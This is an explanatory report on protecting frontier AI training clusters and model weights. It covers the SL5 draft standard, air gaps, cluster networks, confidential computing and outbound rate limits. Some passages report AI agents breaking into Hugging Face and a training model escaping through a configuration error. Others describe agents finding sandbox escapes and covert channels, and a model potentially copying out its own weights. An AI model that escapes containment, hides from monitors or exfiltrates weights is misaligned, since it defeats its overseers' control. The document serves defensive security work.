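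Thiergart and colleagues admit that "best-available defensive measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They still require staging, screening and investment in better detection, but they list whether good enough detection is possible as an open question. For now, a laboratory that follows the draft is well protected against outsiders who try to connect to its network, but much less so against those who can get a document into its training data.

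### RAND's data center for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, proposes a smaller and more rigid design for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it. These facilities would hold finished models at SL5, with strict partitions between systems. Data would move between partitions through data diodes and formally verified protocols.

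Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design follows its specification for every possible input. Testing can't cover every input, because a 100-byte request can take 2⁸⁰⁰ different forms. However, a proof doesn't show that the specification itself is right, and each added feature makes the proof harder to write. RAND therefore proposes minimal, purpose-built systems and applies the security requirements at every stage, from the first concept to the circuits.

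A data center that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, which a single diode can't provide. A designer can use two diodes, one for incoming requests and one for outgoing answers. Together they form a two-way connection, so security depends heavily on the checks along each path. Prompts are free text, and proving that the system handles them correctly gives little assurance about how the model will respond.

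In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable. It now says that proven technologies are enough to build this kind of center today, but it also recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes, so its claim applies to the components and not yet to a working facility. The main change is that the task is smaller, because RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

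An emergency service could use the same model and software for months and lose little. But researchers developing a model alter the training code daily, bring in new data and examine unexpected failures, and each change to a verified component would require a new proof. A company could develop a model on a network like the draft's and then run the finished version in one of RAND's centers. The center would protect the copy in use but could not prevent a theft during training.

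### Which flows an air gap can bear

How well a laboratory could work behind an air gap depends on what it has to bring in and send out.

| What crosses | Direction | How it could cross | Can an air gap bear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data for training | In | One-way link from staging | Yes, but screening is weak |
| Software packages | In | Internal library of approved versions | Yes, with delays |
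| Security patches | In | One-way link or disc | Yes, if staff act quickly |
| Live websites for AI agents | Both | Stored copies and simulations instead | No |
| Outside services for logins, logs and measurements | Both | The company runs its own inside | No |
| Evaluations by outside testers | Both | Testers visit, or tests go in and scores come out | Mostly |
| Finished models | Out | Encrypted drive under the two-person rule | Yes, if rare |
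| Customers' prompts and answers | Both | A separate public network | No |

Training data would take much longer to screen properly than to move across the gap. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. A diode running at 10 gigabits per second could pass that in about 13 hours.

Delaying the import of software packages can be useful, because other users may discover a malicious package before the laboratory installs it. Patches are more urgent. A known flaw is less dangerous on a network that outsiders can't reach, but AI agents and malicious insiders could still exploit it. Waiting for an official release can also be a mistake. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* describes a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the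 cause in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not publish a new version until OpenAI reported the flaw. Like most other users, a laboratory that imported only published versions would have kept the flaw for months.

Outside evaluations are manageable because test questions and scores are small files, and a testing team can work inside the facility if it passes the company's vetting. Finished models are large but rarely leave the isolated network. Once a company sends one to its public service, the air gap no longer protects that model.

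An air gap can't support data flows that need a quick reply from outside. A laboratory has no substitute for customers, but it can try to build one for the websites that AI agents learn by using.

### OpenAI takes its training offline

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training. According to the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the models now use an "offline world", a stored version of the web where they can still learn to browse, search and use applications.

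OpenAI made this change in stages after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It first paused all research-cluster work in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then assessed each kind of work before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to upgraded environments. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

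At that stage OpenAI still kept some outside connections for measurements, logging and logins. It later had its own agents attack these services, and the agents found flaws in almost all of them that gave limited forms of internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. The finding is a good argument for the draft standard's complete ban on outside connections, because any company might think these routine services harmless.

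On September 20 a model in training got out through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused frontier training until October 1. During the pause, teams of agents searched the environment for weaknesses. They found no way to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the company's monitors, but they did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and hidden channels through which agents on separate machines could communicate. OpenAI used these discoveries to strengthen its defenses and contributed fixes to open-source software, including Linux. It has since reserved computing power for continuous testing of this kind and uses the results to decide whether training can go ahead safely.

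OpenAI's restriction on internet access covers training and most testing. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* quotes the company as saying live access isn't necessary for training and "most evaluation". Agents can still use browsers, coding environments and other tools inside the boundary, but may communicate only with approved agents. Models get broader access later, when employees or customers use them.

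It isn't clear how complete the isolation is. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reported that OpenAI considers total isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three layers of containment: sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters "that cut the entire cluster off from the internet". OpenAI may have removed the remaining connections in the meantime, or it may not count tightly restricted links to particular services as internet access.

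OpenAI also designed these measures mainly to protect the outside world from its models, whereas an SL5 air gap must also keep foreign intelligence services out. The two aims overlap because a spy who gets into the cluster still needs a way to send data out. But the announced measures do not require researchers to work from secure rooms, so an attacker could still try to reach the cluster through their laptops and accounts.

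Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in October that a true air gap would effectively mean moving research teams into data centers. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* also reports that he doubts the security benefit would justify this burden if only one company took it on. Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers could stay in their offices, but the company would have to rebuild those offices to SCIF standards, which its competitors might not do.

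UNN also quotes a post on X by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who described a more everyday problem. Training runs need many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments in which models train. A sound boundary may have a hole in it within days because someone needed a new tool. RAND's fixed software has its greatest advantage in avoiding this kind of change.

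Anthropic has also disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie. OpenAI says it will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it hasn't said what those safeguards would be. In its November post, OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had shown that sandboxing alone shouldn't be relied on to contain highly capable models. The company said it now also monitors them in most settings.

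## Inside the training cluster

An air gap blocks outside connections, but the machines inside a cluster still have to communicate with each other. An intruder, disloyal administrator or AI agent that takes over one machine can try to reach the others through these internal connections.

### Five networks

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, divides an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. Five kinds of network connect machines within each zone and across zones.

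| Network | What it connects | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-to-chip links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink | Accelerators in one server or rack | Partial results of calculations that several chips share |
| Fast fabric, using InfiniBand or Ethernet | Servers in different racks | Corrections to the weights, and intermediate results |
| Storage network | Servers and storage systems | Training data and checkpoints |
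| Front end | The cluster and the company's other networks | Logins, code, new jobs and progress measurements |
| Management network | Administrators and a small controller in each server | Commands to start, repair or reconfigure servers |

The networks run at very different speeds. Each NVIDIA Blackwell chip's NVLink connection carries about 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, so it could transfer two terabytes, the size of a trillion-weight model, in just over two seconds. A 400-gigabit port on the fast fabric would need 40 seconds. A one-gigabit management port would need almost four and a half hours, which is still fast enough to carry a complete model out overnight. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report based on input from 21 experts, lists management networks among the routes a thief could use to remove weights.

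The storage network needs particular care because it carries checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that a checkpoint is used to recover a long training run and is also a portable copy of the model. It recommends treating the systems that store checkpoints as highly privileged, with strong controls on who can read or change them. A saboteur might choose to alter a checkpoint because the next restart would load the altered weights into every accelerator.

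### Why the fast networks trust every machine

When one server sends data to another over an ordinary network, the receiving operating system checks each packet and copies its contents to the right program. The fast fabric avoids this work with remote direct memory access (RDMA). A program sets aside a region of memory and gives a key to its partner on another server. The partner's network card can then read or write that region without involving the first server's processor. This saves time, but the data bypasses the operating system, where firewall and security software would normally inspect it.

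The design comes from scientific supercomputers, where one organization usually ran all the machines and admitted only known users. Checking every exchange between parts of the same program would have slowed the work for little benefit. According to SecurityWeek, a Lava Labs report found that systems designed for trusted operators now run valuable work for unrelated customers.

Inspection is difficult to add later because the cluster's network carries so much traffic. If 20,000 accelerators each have a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, the network can carry 8,000 terabits per second, and inspecting all of it would take 8,000 firewalls that each handle one terabit per second. Inspection also adds delay. In many training methods, every accelerator waits for the slowest exchange before it continues, so a few extra microseconds on one path can hold up the whole job.

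The Foundation for American Innovation compared this architecture with widely used security standards, including NIST's cybersecurity framework and control catalogues, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. It considered only data centers that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It concluded that the standards remain a good basis for security, but that they assume most dangerous traffic crosses the data center's outer boundary and operators can place inspection points wherever needed. In a training cluster, most traffic stays inside, and accelerator fabrics have no inspection points. The foundation also found that the standards lack a common vocabulary for events such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering. It recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where a cluster needs something different.

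### Partitions and smarter network cards

Segmentation divides a network into groups of machines and blocks communication between the groups. On InfiniBand, administrators do this with partition keys. Each packet carries a 16-bit key, of which 15 bits identify the partition and one shows whether the sender is a full or limited member. The receiving network card compares the key with its list and discards packets from other partitions. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition, while limited members can communicate only with full members. A company could make its storage servers full members and its computing servers limited members, so that each computing server could reach storage but not other computing servers.

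A partition key is a label that isn't secret and doesn't encrypt anything. The protection depends on the subnet manager, the software that tells each card and switch which keys to accept. Anyone who takes over the subnet manager can change the partitions. Ethernet fabrics have comparable ways to separate groups, which similarly depend on whoever configures the switches.

Partitions can isolate jobs from each other, but they do little to contain an intruder within a job. If 16,000 of a cluster's 20,000 accelerators train the main model and the other 4,000 run experiments, partitions can keep a faulty experiment away from the main run. But an intruder on one of the main run's servers can still exchange data with the rest of that run, because the training method requires its servers to communicate. Partitions therefore help a company less during its largest and most valuable job than when it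 runs many small ones.

Some network cards, often called data processing units, have their own processors and operating system. They can filter, encrypt and record a server's traffic independently of the server, so an intruder who controls the server's operating system doesn't automatically control the filter. But they also add software that the company has to trust. The Foundation for American Innovation counts these cards, ordinary network cards and switches among the components that add to what a company must trust, and notes that buyers have little leverage because few companies make them. If every server has the same model of card, one flaw in its firmware (built-in software) could affect the whole cluster.

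### The controllers beneath the operating system

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a separate computer on the main circuit board. It keeps running when the server's operating system crashes, and administrators reach it over the management network. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the controller can change startup settings, install firmware and control how the server boots. Malicious firmware can remain after administrators reinstall the operating system or replace the disk. An intruder who controls the management network could therefore install malicious firmware on thousands of servers, below the level where intrusion-detection software runs.

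A company can't simply disconnect these controllers. If each of a cluster's 20,000 accelerators failed once every five years on average, one would fail about every two hours. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed machine can halt a weeks-long training run. Administrators need to restart or isolate it quickly, and sending someone to press a button each time would waste a lot of expensive computing time.

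A flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's controller software that many server makers build into their products, let attackers bypass the login remotely. BeyondMachines' *AMI MegaRAC Vulnerability that enables server takeover is actively exploited* gives its severity as 10.0, the highest possible score, and warns that an attacker could take over the server completely and might destroy hardware. The security company that found the flaw disclosed it in March 2025, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

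In June CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated exploitation of the flaw "active" and its technical impact "total", according to the official record, MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass*. On June 25 CISA added the flaw to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Eclypsium says it was the first controller flaw on that list. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives a deadline of July 16 to apply the maker's fix or stop using the product. That deadline bound federal civilian agencies, but a private AI company could set its own. The entry also lists nine NetApp products as affected, which shows that one supplier's mistake can reach equipment sold under other names.

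The Foundation for American Innovation proposes treating the management network as "Tier-0", administrators' term for systems that control all the others, such as the servers that decide who may log in. It advises companies to isolate the network, harden every path to the controllers, monitor them where possible and vet the firms that supply firmware. In practice, administrators might use dedicated computers that can't open email or websites, and an ordinary researcher's login wouldn't work there. The network should also block controllers from contacting each other, since they rarely need to and an intruder could otherwise spread from one to the next.

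This proposal deserves priority over most changes to the fast fabric. Management traffic is light and slow enough to inspect and filter, and few people need access to it, so a company can apply familiar security methods there without slowing training.

### How confidential computing works

Encryption protects weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Anyone with full control of the server might then read them from memory. Confidential computing tries to prevent this with a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware closes to administrators, the operating system and the rest of the machine.

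Suppose a laboratory wants to load an encrypted model onto a server. The process begins with measured boot. A small piece of trusted hardware calculates a hash of the first program before it runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. Each program then measures the next, and the hardware combines the results:

new record = H(old record, H(next program)),

where H is the hash function. The final record depends on every program and on their order, so malicious code can't remove evidence that it ran. Measured boot only keeps the record. A related feature, secure boot, refuses to start programs without an approved signature.

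The second step is attestation. A verifier on another machine sends the server a fresh random number. The server replies with a report containing its record and that number, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved values. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. On an NVIDIA system, both the main processor and the accelerator must be attested.

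If both reports are acceptable, a separate service called a key broker releases the key that decrypts the model. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the purpose of this arrangement is to keep the model encrypted until the hardware has shown that the environment is secure. A laboratory that rents its servers should run the verifier and key broker itself, because otherwise the cloud operator could approve its own machines.

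Finally, the key arrives in the main processor's protected memory, where software decrypts the weights. The processor encrypts them again before sending them to the accelerator, which decrypts them for use. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose a stricter requirement that data stay encrypted from its origin until it is inside the accelerator, so that the main processor never holds a readable copy.

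A successful attestation shows that the server started with approved software, but that software may still have flaws. NVIDIA's design doesn't cover attacks on availability, since an operator can always refuse to run a job or stop it. It also doesn't protect storage outside the protected environment or network connections between applications, so a laboratory would have to secure those separately.

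### What current NVIDIA systems encrypt

NVIDIA has quickly extended confidential computing to larger groups of accelerators. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed the Blackwell B200 for confidential use only one at a time, while eight of the older Hopper accelerators could work together. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026) had tested eight B200s in one server with encrypted NVLink connections for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. NVIDIA claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects a whole rack and runs nearly as fast as it would without encryption.

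The system that Asad and Grunseid tested encrypts the main processor's memory, the data and commands sent between that processor and the accelerators, and the traffic between accelerators. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the hardware controls access to the accelerator's own memory but leaves its contents unencrypted, because decrypting weights at every use would be too slow. Asad and Grunseid describe this memory as encrypted, but they tested only performance and assumed the security guarantees held.

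Published slowdowns from confidential computing vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) both tested NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper accelerator.

| Source | Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | Inference on H100 accelerators | 4–8% less output |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | Inference on one H100 with many simultaneous requests | 11.5–20.2% less output |
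| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on one B200, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on one B200, modified software | Usually about 1% or less |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on four or eight B200s, modified software | 1.5% less on four, about 3% less on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | Steps take 11–13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s with less precise 8-bit numbers | Steps take 24% longer |

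Much of the variation comes from software. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds each time the main processor gives an accelerator a task. In one test, producing each piece of text took about 185 tasks, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51. Bundling many tasks into one command removes most of this delay. Another large slowdown occurred because the main processor waited for each result before preparing the next task, and a software change fixed this too.

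Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between accelerators. Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11–18% and made small transfers take about four times as long. It slows training more than inference because accelerators exchange so much data during training. At a 13% slowdown, a 100-day training run would take 113 days, or the company would need about 13% more accelerators to finish on time, even if speed rose in proportion to their number.

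The slowdown is probably greater for a frontier training run, which uses thousands of accelerators in many servers, than in the test, which used one server. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's current system blocks direct transfers between a network card and an accelerator's memory, so data for another server has to go through both main processors. This removes much of the benefit of RDMA. A new industry standard, TDISP, should eventually let network cards and accelerators join the protected environment directly, but the tested system doesn't support it yet.

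Confidential mode also disables detailed measurements of the accelerator's work because they could leak protected data. Engineers use these measurements to find out why a program is slow. An inference service that runs the same software for months can do without them, but a team trying out new training methods needs them much more.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and their results for well-tuned inference resemble NVIDIA's claim of minimal overhead. They also published unfavorable figures and compared the same server with the protection on and off. Independent evidence on security is thinner. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified (2025)* attempts to reconstruct NVIDIA's design from fragmented and incomplete disclosures. Only one component was open source, so the researchers had to speculate about parts they couldn't test. They reported the weaknesses they found to NVIDIA.

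### Three gaps in the protection

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues name three ways commercial accelerators fall short of SL5. One is that Blackwell relies on the main processor's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who defeats that environment may also defeat the accelerator's protection. They call for accelerators that verify their own software, control their own memory and identify each other without the main processor's help. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, doesn't require trusting the main processor, but a laboratory can't reconfigure a Blackwell server to work the same way.

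Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. In October 2025, academic researchers reported that, with physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they had extracted secret attestation keys from protected environments made by Intel and AMD. The keys let them make an unprotected system appear protected, and they showed that this undermined NVIDIA's protection too. The draft SL5 standard would require tamper protection around every part of an accelerator that holds readable data, and suggests that the chip might erase its secrets when it detects an attack. Until such chips exist, a laboratory has to rely on locked racks, guards and the two-person rule.

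The remaining gap is what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which someone combines individually harmless operations to extract data. For example, a model multiplies tables of weights by lists of input numbers. If a list is all zeros except for a single 1, the result is one column of the table. Multiplying numbers and returning results are both ordinary operations, but someone who could choose any input and see every result could copy the whole table one column at a time.

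Approving each operation separately therefore isn't enough. Twenty approved operations can form about ten trillion different ten-step sequences, too many to review individually. The draft suggests having the accelerator accept only approved sequences, or merging many operations into larger programs that experts have checked as a whole. Both suit a finished model that performs the same calculation every time. The draft leaves open whether they can work for training or for research into a model's internal workings.

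The first two gaps require new hardware, so Thiergart and colleagues advise laboratories to approach chip makers while future designs are still being planned. A large buyer may be able to influence those designs, but a smaller laboratory has to buy what is already on the market.

### Rented, owned and classified clusters

A laboratory that rents a cluster usually controls the software on its servers, while the cloud operator controls the hardware and the networks between them. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem in which customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to protect its equipment from both. Other customers may share the network or even an accelerator. If the operator doesn't clear an accelerator's memory properly, the next customer may find remnants of the previous one's data. Government systems that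 handle secrets of different levels at different times carry the same risk, so staff have to clear or remove the storage between sessions.

| | Rented cluster | Developer's own cluster | Classified supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the hardware and networks | Cloud operator | Developer | Government laboratory |
| Who else may use it | Possibly other customers | Only the developer's staff and AI agents | Cleared staff with a need to know |
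| Who can physically reach it | Operator's staff and contractors | Developer's staff and contractors | Cleared staff and escorted visitors |
| Main benefit of confidential computing | Protection from the operator and other customers | Protection from administrators and intruders | An extra layer inside an already protected facility |

Confidential computing is most useful on a rented cluster, but the exclusion of physical attacks from its threat model also matters most there, because the operator's staff can open the servers. Renting the whole cluster keeps other customers off it, but the operator still has access. Jain and colleagues think training is less exposed than serving a model to the public, since training takes place on a few closely managed clusters and the weights keep changing. A finished model may stay in the memory of rented accelerators for months. The group's software scatters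 its weights through memory to make a stolen copy harder to reconstruct. They present this as a way to make attacks more difficult, not as a substitute for secrecy.

A developer with its own cluster can choose the equipment, isolate the management network and decide who enters the building. Its administrators then have the powers a cloud operator's staff would otherwise have, so ownership helps only if the developer supervises them at least as well as a cloud operator supervises its staff. The developer still depends on the same few makers of accelerators and network cards.

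A classified supercomputer may use commercial chips too. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses AMD accelerators to simulate nuclear weapons. The government relies heavily on protections around the machine, including clearances, guarded buildings and separate networks. These protections make it safer to let machines on the fast fabric trust each other, though they wouldn't stop a cleared insider like Klaus Fuchs. The users are also a known group, whereas Guo and Tomlinson expect many AI data centers to accept requests from the public through a gateway. A private laboratory that buys similar hardware doesn't get these protections with it.

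### One model at three weapons laboratories

The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, hold valuable datasets that they can't easily share, even with each other. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a roughly year-long project in which they built a prototype AI model together without pooling their data.

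The three laboratories used federated learning, in which each laboratory trained a copy of the model on its own data. At the end of each phase, software collected the three sets of weights, averaged them and returned the result to all three. If one weight had reached 0.30 at the first laboratory, 0.36 at the second and 0.42 at the third, each would begin the next phase with 0.36. NVIDIA's open-source software NVFlare coordinated the exchange. Executives at the laboratories signed a memorandum that set the rules for transferring weights and managing data.

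The project shows that separate secure sites can train one model, but exchanging only weights doesn't keep their datasets completely apart, because weights can retain traces of training data. The laboratories are still studying how to prevent the model from memorizing or reproducing that data. This risk is easier to accept among three laboratories that work for the same government agency and already have cleared staff. The agency eventually aims to train on classified data, but it is unclear from the published account whether the prototype did so.

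A frontier AI company has nearly the opposite priorities. Much of its training data comes from the public web, while its weights are what a thief most wants, and a method that repeatedly sends complete weights between sites exposes them. Since the draft SL5 standard bars direct links between weight enclaves at different facilities, Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, might instead exchange training updates once a day on encrypted drives. The weapons laboratories' phased exchanges make such a schedule more plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a frontier model would train well on it.

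## Limiting how much data can leave

Encryption, network partitions and protected hardware can all have flaws, but an intruder who gets past them still has to move the weights out of the network. An outbound limit slows this step by capping how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Unlike most security measures, it works better when the stolen file is larger. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to prevent weight theft even if other defenses fail and nobody notices the attempt.

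### How long a theft would take

The basic calculation is

time = compressed size in bits ÷ outbound rate in bits per second.

For example, a model with two trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 16 trillion bits. If a thief can compress the file fourfold, it shrinks to 4 trillion bits (500 gigabytes).

| Outbound rate | Time for the file to leave |
|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 40 seconds |
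| 1 Gbit/s | 67 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 46 days |
| 127 kbit/s | One year |

Below about 127 kilobits per second, stealing the model's weights takes more than a year. If the company cuts the link halfway through, the thief has a model missing half its weights, which probably won't work, whereas half of a set of stolen emails would still be useful.

A long theft also gives the company more chances to notice. If each day of copying carried a 2% chance of discovery, the company would have about a 60% chance of discovering a 46-day theft before it finished, and a 99.9% chance for a one-year theft.

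The fourfold compression is only an assumption. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports shrinking weights far below the size at which companies normally store them, mainly in tests on small open models. A company should therefore leave a margin when it sets the limit. If a thief could compress the file in the example to half the assumed size, a limit meant to make the theft take a year would make it take six months.

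Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to base the rate limit on the model's size and the attackers they expect, so that theft isn't feasible within an acceptable time, but they don't specify a rate. Making theft take a year may be plenty for a model that a better one will replace in six months, but not for one that could remain dangerous for a decade.

The rate in the formula has to be the total for every way out, including the management network, across all enclaves that hold a copy of the model. If two enclaves held the same model and each had its own 127-kilobit-per-second link, an intruder in both could take half the file from each and finish in six months.

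### What fits through a slow link

A token of English text averages about four characters, or 32 bits. A link of 127 kilobits per second can therefore carry about 4,000 tokens per second, enough for 80 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second each. That could serve a few hundred researchers, since they spend much of their time reading and thinking.

AI agents would fill the link much sooner because they rarely pause and the code they write for experiments has to leave the enclave to run. A thousand agents that each sent 50 tokens per second would need 1.6 megabits per second, which is enough to send out the example file in 29 days. A laboratory that automated most of its research would therefore face constant pressure to raise the limit.

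This method does not work for a public service, because any limit low enough to prevent theft of the example file would also block most of the answers sent to customers. A service that sends 10 million tokens per second needs 320 megabits per second, and at that rate the file could leave in about three and a half hours.

The company could divide such a service into 1,000 groups of servers, each with its own limit of 320 kilobits per second. An intruder who controlled one group would need 145 days to take the file. An intruder who controlled all of them would again need three and a half hours, so the division helps only if no shared login system or administrator account gives access to all of them.

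The limit doesn't apply to incoming data, but the receiver's confirmations count as outgoing traffic. If the receiver sent a 40-byte confirmation for every two packets of 1,500 bytes, importing 60 terabytes of training text would produce 800 gigabytes of confirmations. At 127 kilobits per second, sending them would take 19 months. A data diode avoids this problem because it carries data only inward, so no confirmations go back out.

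### Hardware limits and software limits

A software limit is a setting in a firewall, a switch or a cloud provider's network. It is cheap, easy to change and can vary by type of traffic. But an intruder with administrator rights may be able to change it too. If the equipment can carry 100 gigabits per second, an intruder who removed the limit could take the whole example file in 40 seconds, probably before anyone had read the first alert.

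A hardware limit comes from equipment that can't send any faster. A serial line whose circuits can't exceed 115,200 bits per second would take at least 402 days to send the example file, whatever software ran at either end. To raise the limit, someone would have to enter the building and replace the equipment. The laboratory can guard against this with locks, cameras and the two-person rule. The draft requires hardware enforcement for weight enclaves. A laboratory can't quickly correct a limit that is too low, so it needs to measure its normal traffic before setting one.

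The draft also includes NIST's requirement that organizations regularly test their defenses against data theft. A company could send a large file of random numbers toward the boundary and measure how fast it comes out. It could repeat the test from the management network, the backup system and other places where data might have a way out with no limit.

A hardware limit applies equally to all traffic, and per-user accounting also records who is using the capacity. A limit of 127 kilobits per second allows 1.37 gigabytes to leave per day. Divided equally among 1,000 employees, that is 1.37 megabytes each, or about 340,000 tokens of text. An intruder with one employee's account would need about 1,000 years to take the example file within that allowance. Each AI agent would also need its own allowance, or its traffic would count against the employee who started it.

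For a public service, limits on each customer can help where a limit on total output can't. A customer receiving 1,000 tokens per second around the clock would need four years to receive as much data as the example file contains. Splitting the download across many accounts would shorten that time in proportion, so the company would also have to recognize accounts that belong to the same person.

Software has to do this accounting, and an intruder might tamper with that software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list accounting as an addition to the hardware limit, along with monitoring for unusual traffic and hidden data.

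### Getting more work through the same link

The draft suggests that systems needing a lot of data run inside the enclave so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. Research into a model's internal workings is a good example. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the output is two megabytes per token, which would take more than two minutes to send out at 127 kilobits per second. If the analysis runs inside the enclave, only its conclusions have to leave.

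Researchers can also send smaller results, such as only the numbers needed to draw a graph, and then draw the graph on their own computers. A 200-kilobyte picture of the graph would occupy the whole link for about 13 seconds, while 1,000 numbers at four bytes each would take a quarter of a second.

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing this reasoning before the output leaves the enclave. If a model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, sending only the answer would cut the traffic by a factor of 11. But reasoning can reveal that a model is making a mistake or planning something harmful, so any system that checks the reasoning would have to run inside the enclave too.

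Another suggestion is to send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and have a less capable model on the wider SL5 Network carry it out. A 1,000-token plan would take a quarter of a second to send, compared with 13 seconds for a 50,000-token program. The weaker model might write worse code, so this would suit routine experiments better than difficult ones.

The remaining text can be compressed. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, studied how far this can go for text written by language models. Ordinary compression with the common program gzip reduces most text to about a third of its size. A language model can do better because it predicts which tokens are likely to come next. In the ideal case, a token to which the model gives probability *p* takes

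−log₂ *p*

bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The receiver runs the same model to recover the exact text. This reduces text such as Wikipedia articles to about a tenth of its size. If the large model first rewrites its answer more briefly, the result can shrink to about 3% of the original.

The table applies these ratios to the two examples above, starting from 32 bits per token.

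| Form of the text | Tokens per second at 127 kbit/s | Time to steal the example file at the rate a public service needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4,000 | 3.5 hours |
| Ordinary compression | 12,000 | 10 hours |
| Compression with a language model | 40,000 | 35 hours |
| Rewriting, then compression with a language model | 130,000 | 4.8 days |

Compression would help an internal laboratory a lot. If its staff needed only 4,000 tokens per second, compressing the text to a tenth of its size would let the laboratory lower the limit to 12.7 kilobits per second, and the example file would take ten years to leave. Compression would not be enough to protect a public service, because a limit high enough to carry even the most compressed text would still allow the file to be stolen in under five days.

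Achieving these savings takes computing power on both sides of the boundary. The model that decompresses the text has to run outside the enclave, so it can't be one of the models the enclave protects. Rewriting also changes the wording, which may be harmless in a summary but could break a program. Systems that inspect outgoing messages would have to decompress them first.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a method in which a larger model sends a small one only ten bits. The small model attempted a problem, generated ten yes-or-no questions about its approach, and revised its answer using the larger model's replies. On a set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected 23% of those that it had failed and a stronger model had solved. It corrected 19% when it answered the questions itself, so most of the gain came from the extra reasoning rather than the larger model's replies.

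### What Anthropic has said about its limits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. They were among more than 100 new security controls the company introduced around the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic considered the limits more experimental than many of the other controls, which followed established practice elsewhere. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before someone noticed.

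Anthropic reported that setting the limits had the immediate benefit of making intrusions easier to detect, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and how. It also said that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying weights.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the limits as network-level restrictions that make copying multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It also counted them as a defense against its own model, because employees who watch for jobs with unusual outbound traffic would be more likely to catch Claude Opus 4.6 if it tried to copy its weights out.

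These claims are weaker than the draft SL5 standard's aim of making theft infeasible even when nobody detects it. Anthropic describes the limits without giving rates, so outsiders can't apply the formula to them. The protections also don't cover attacks by states that specifically target the company.

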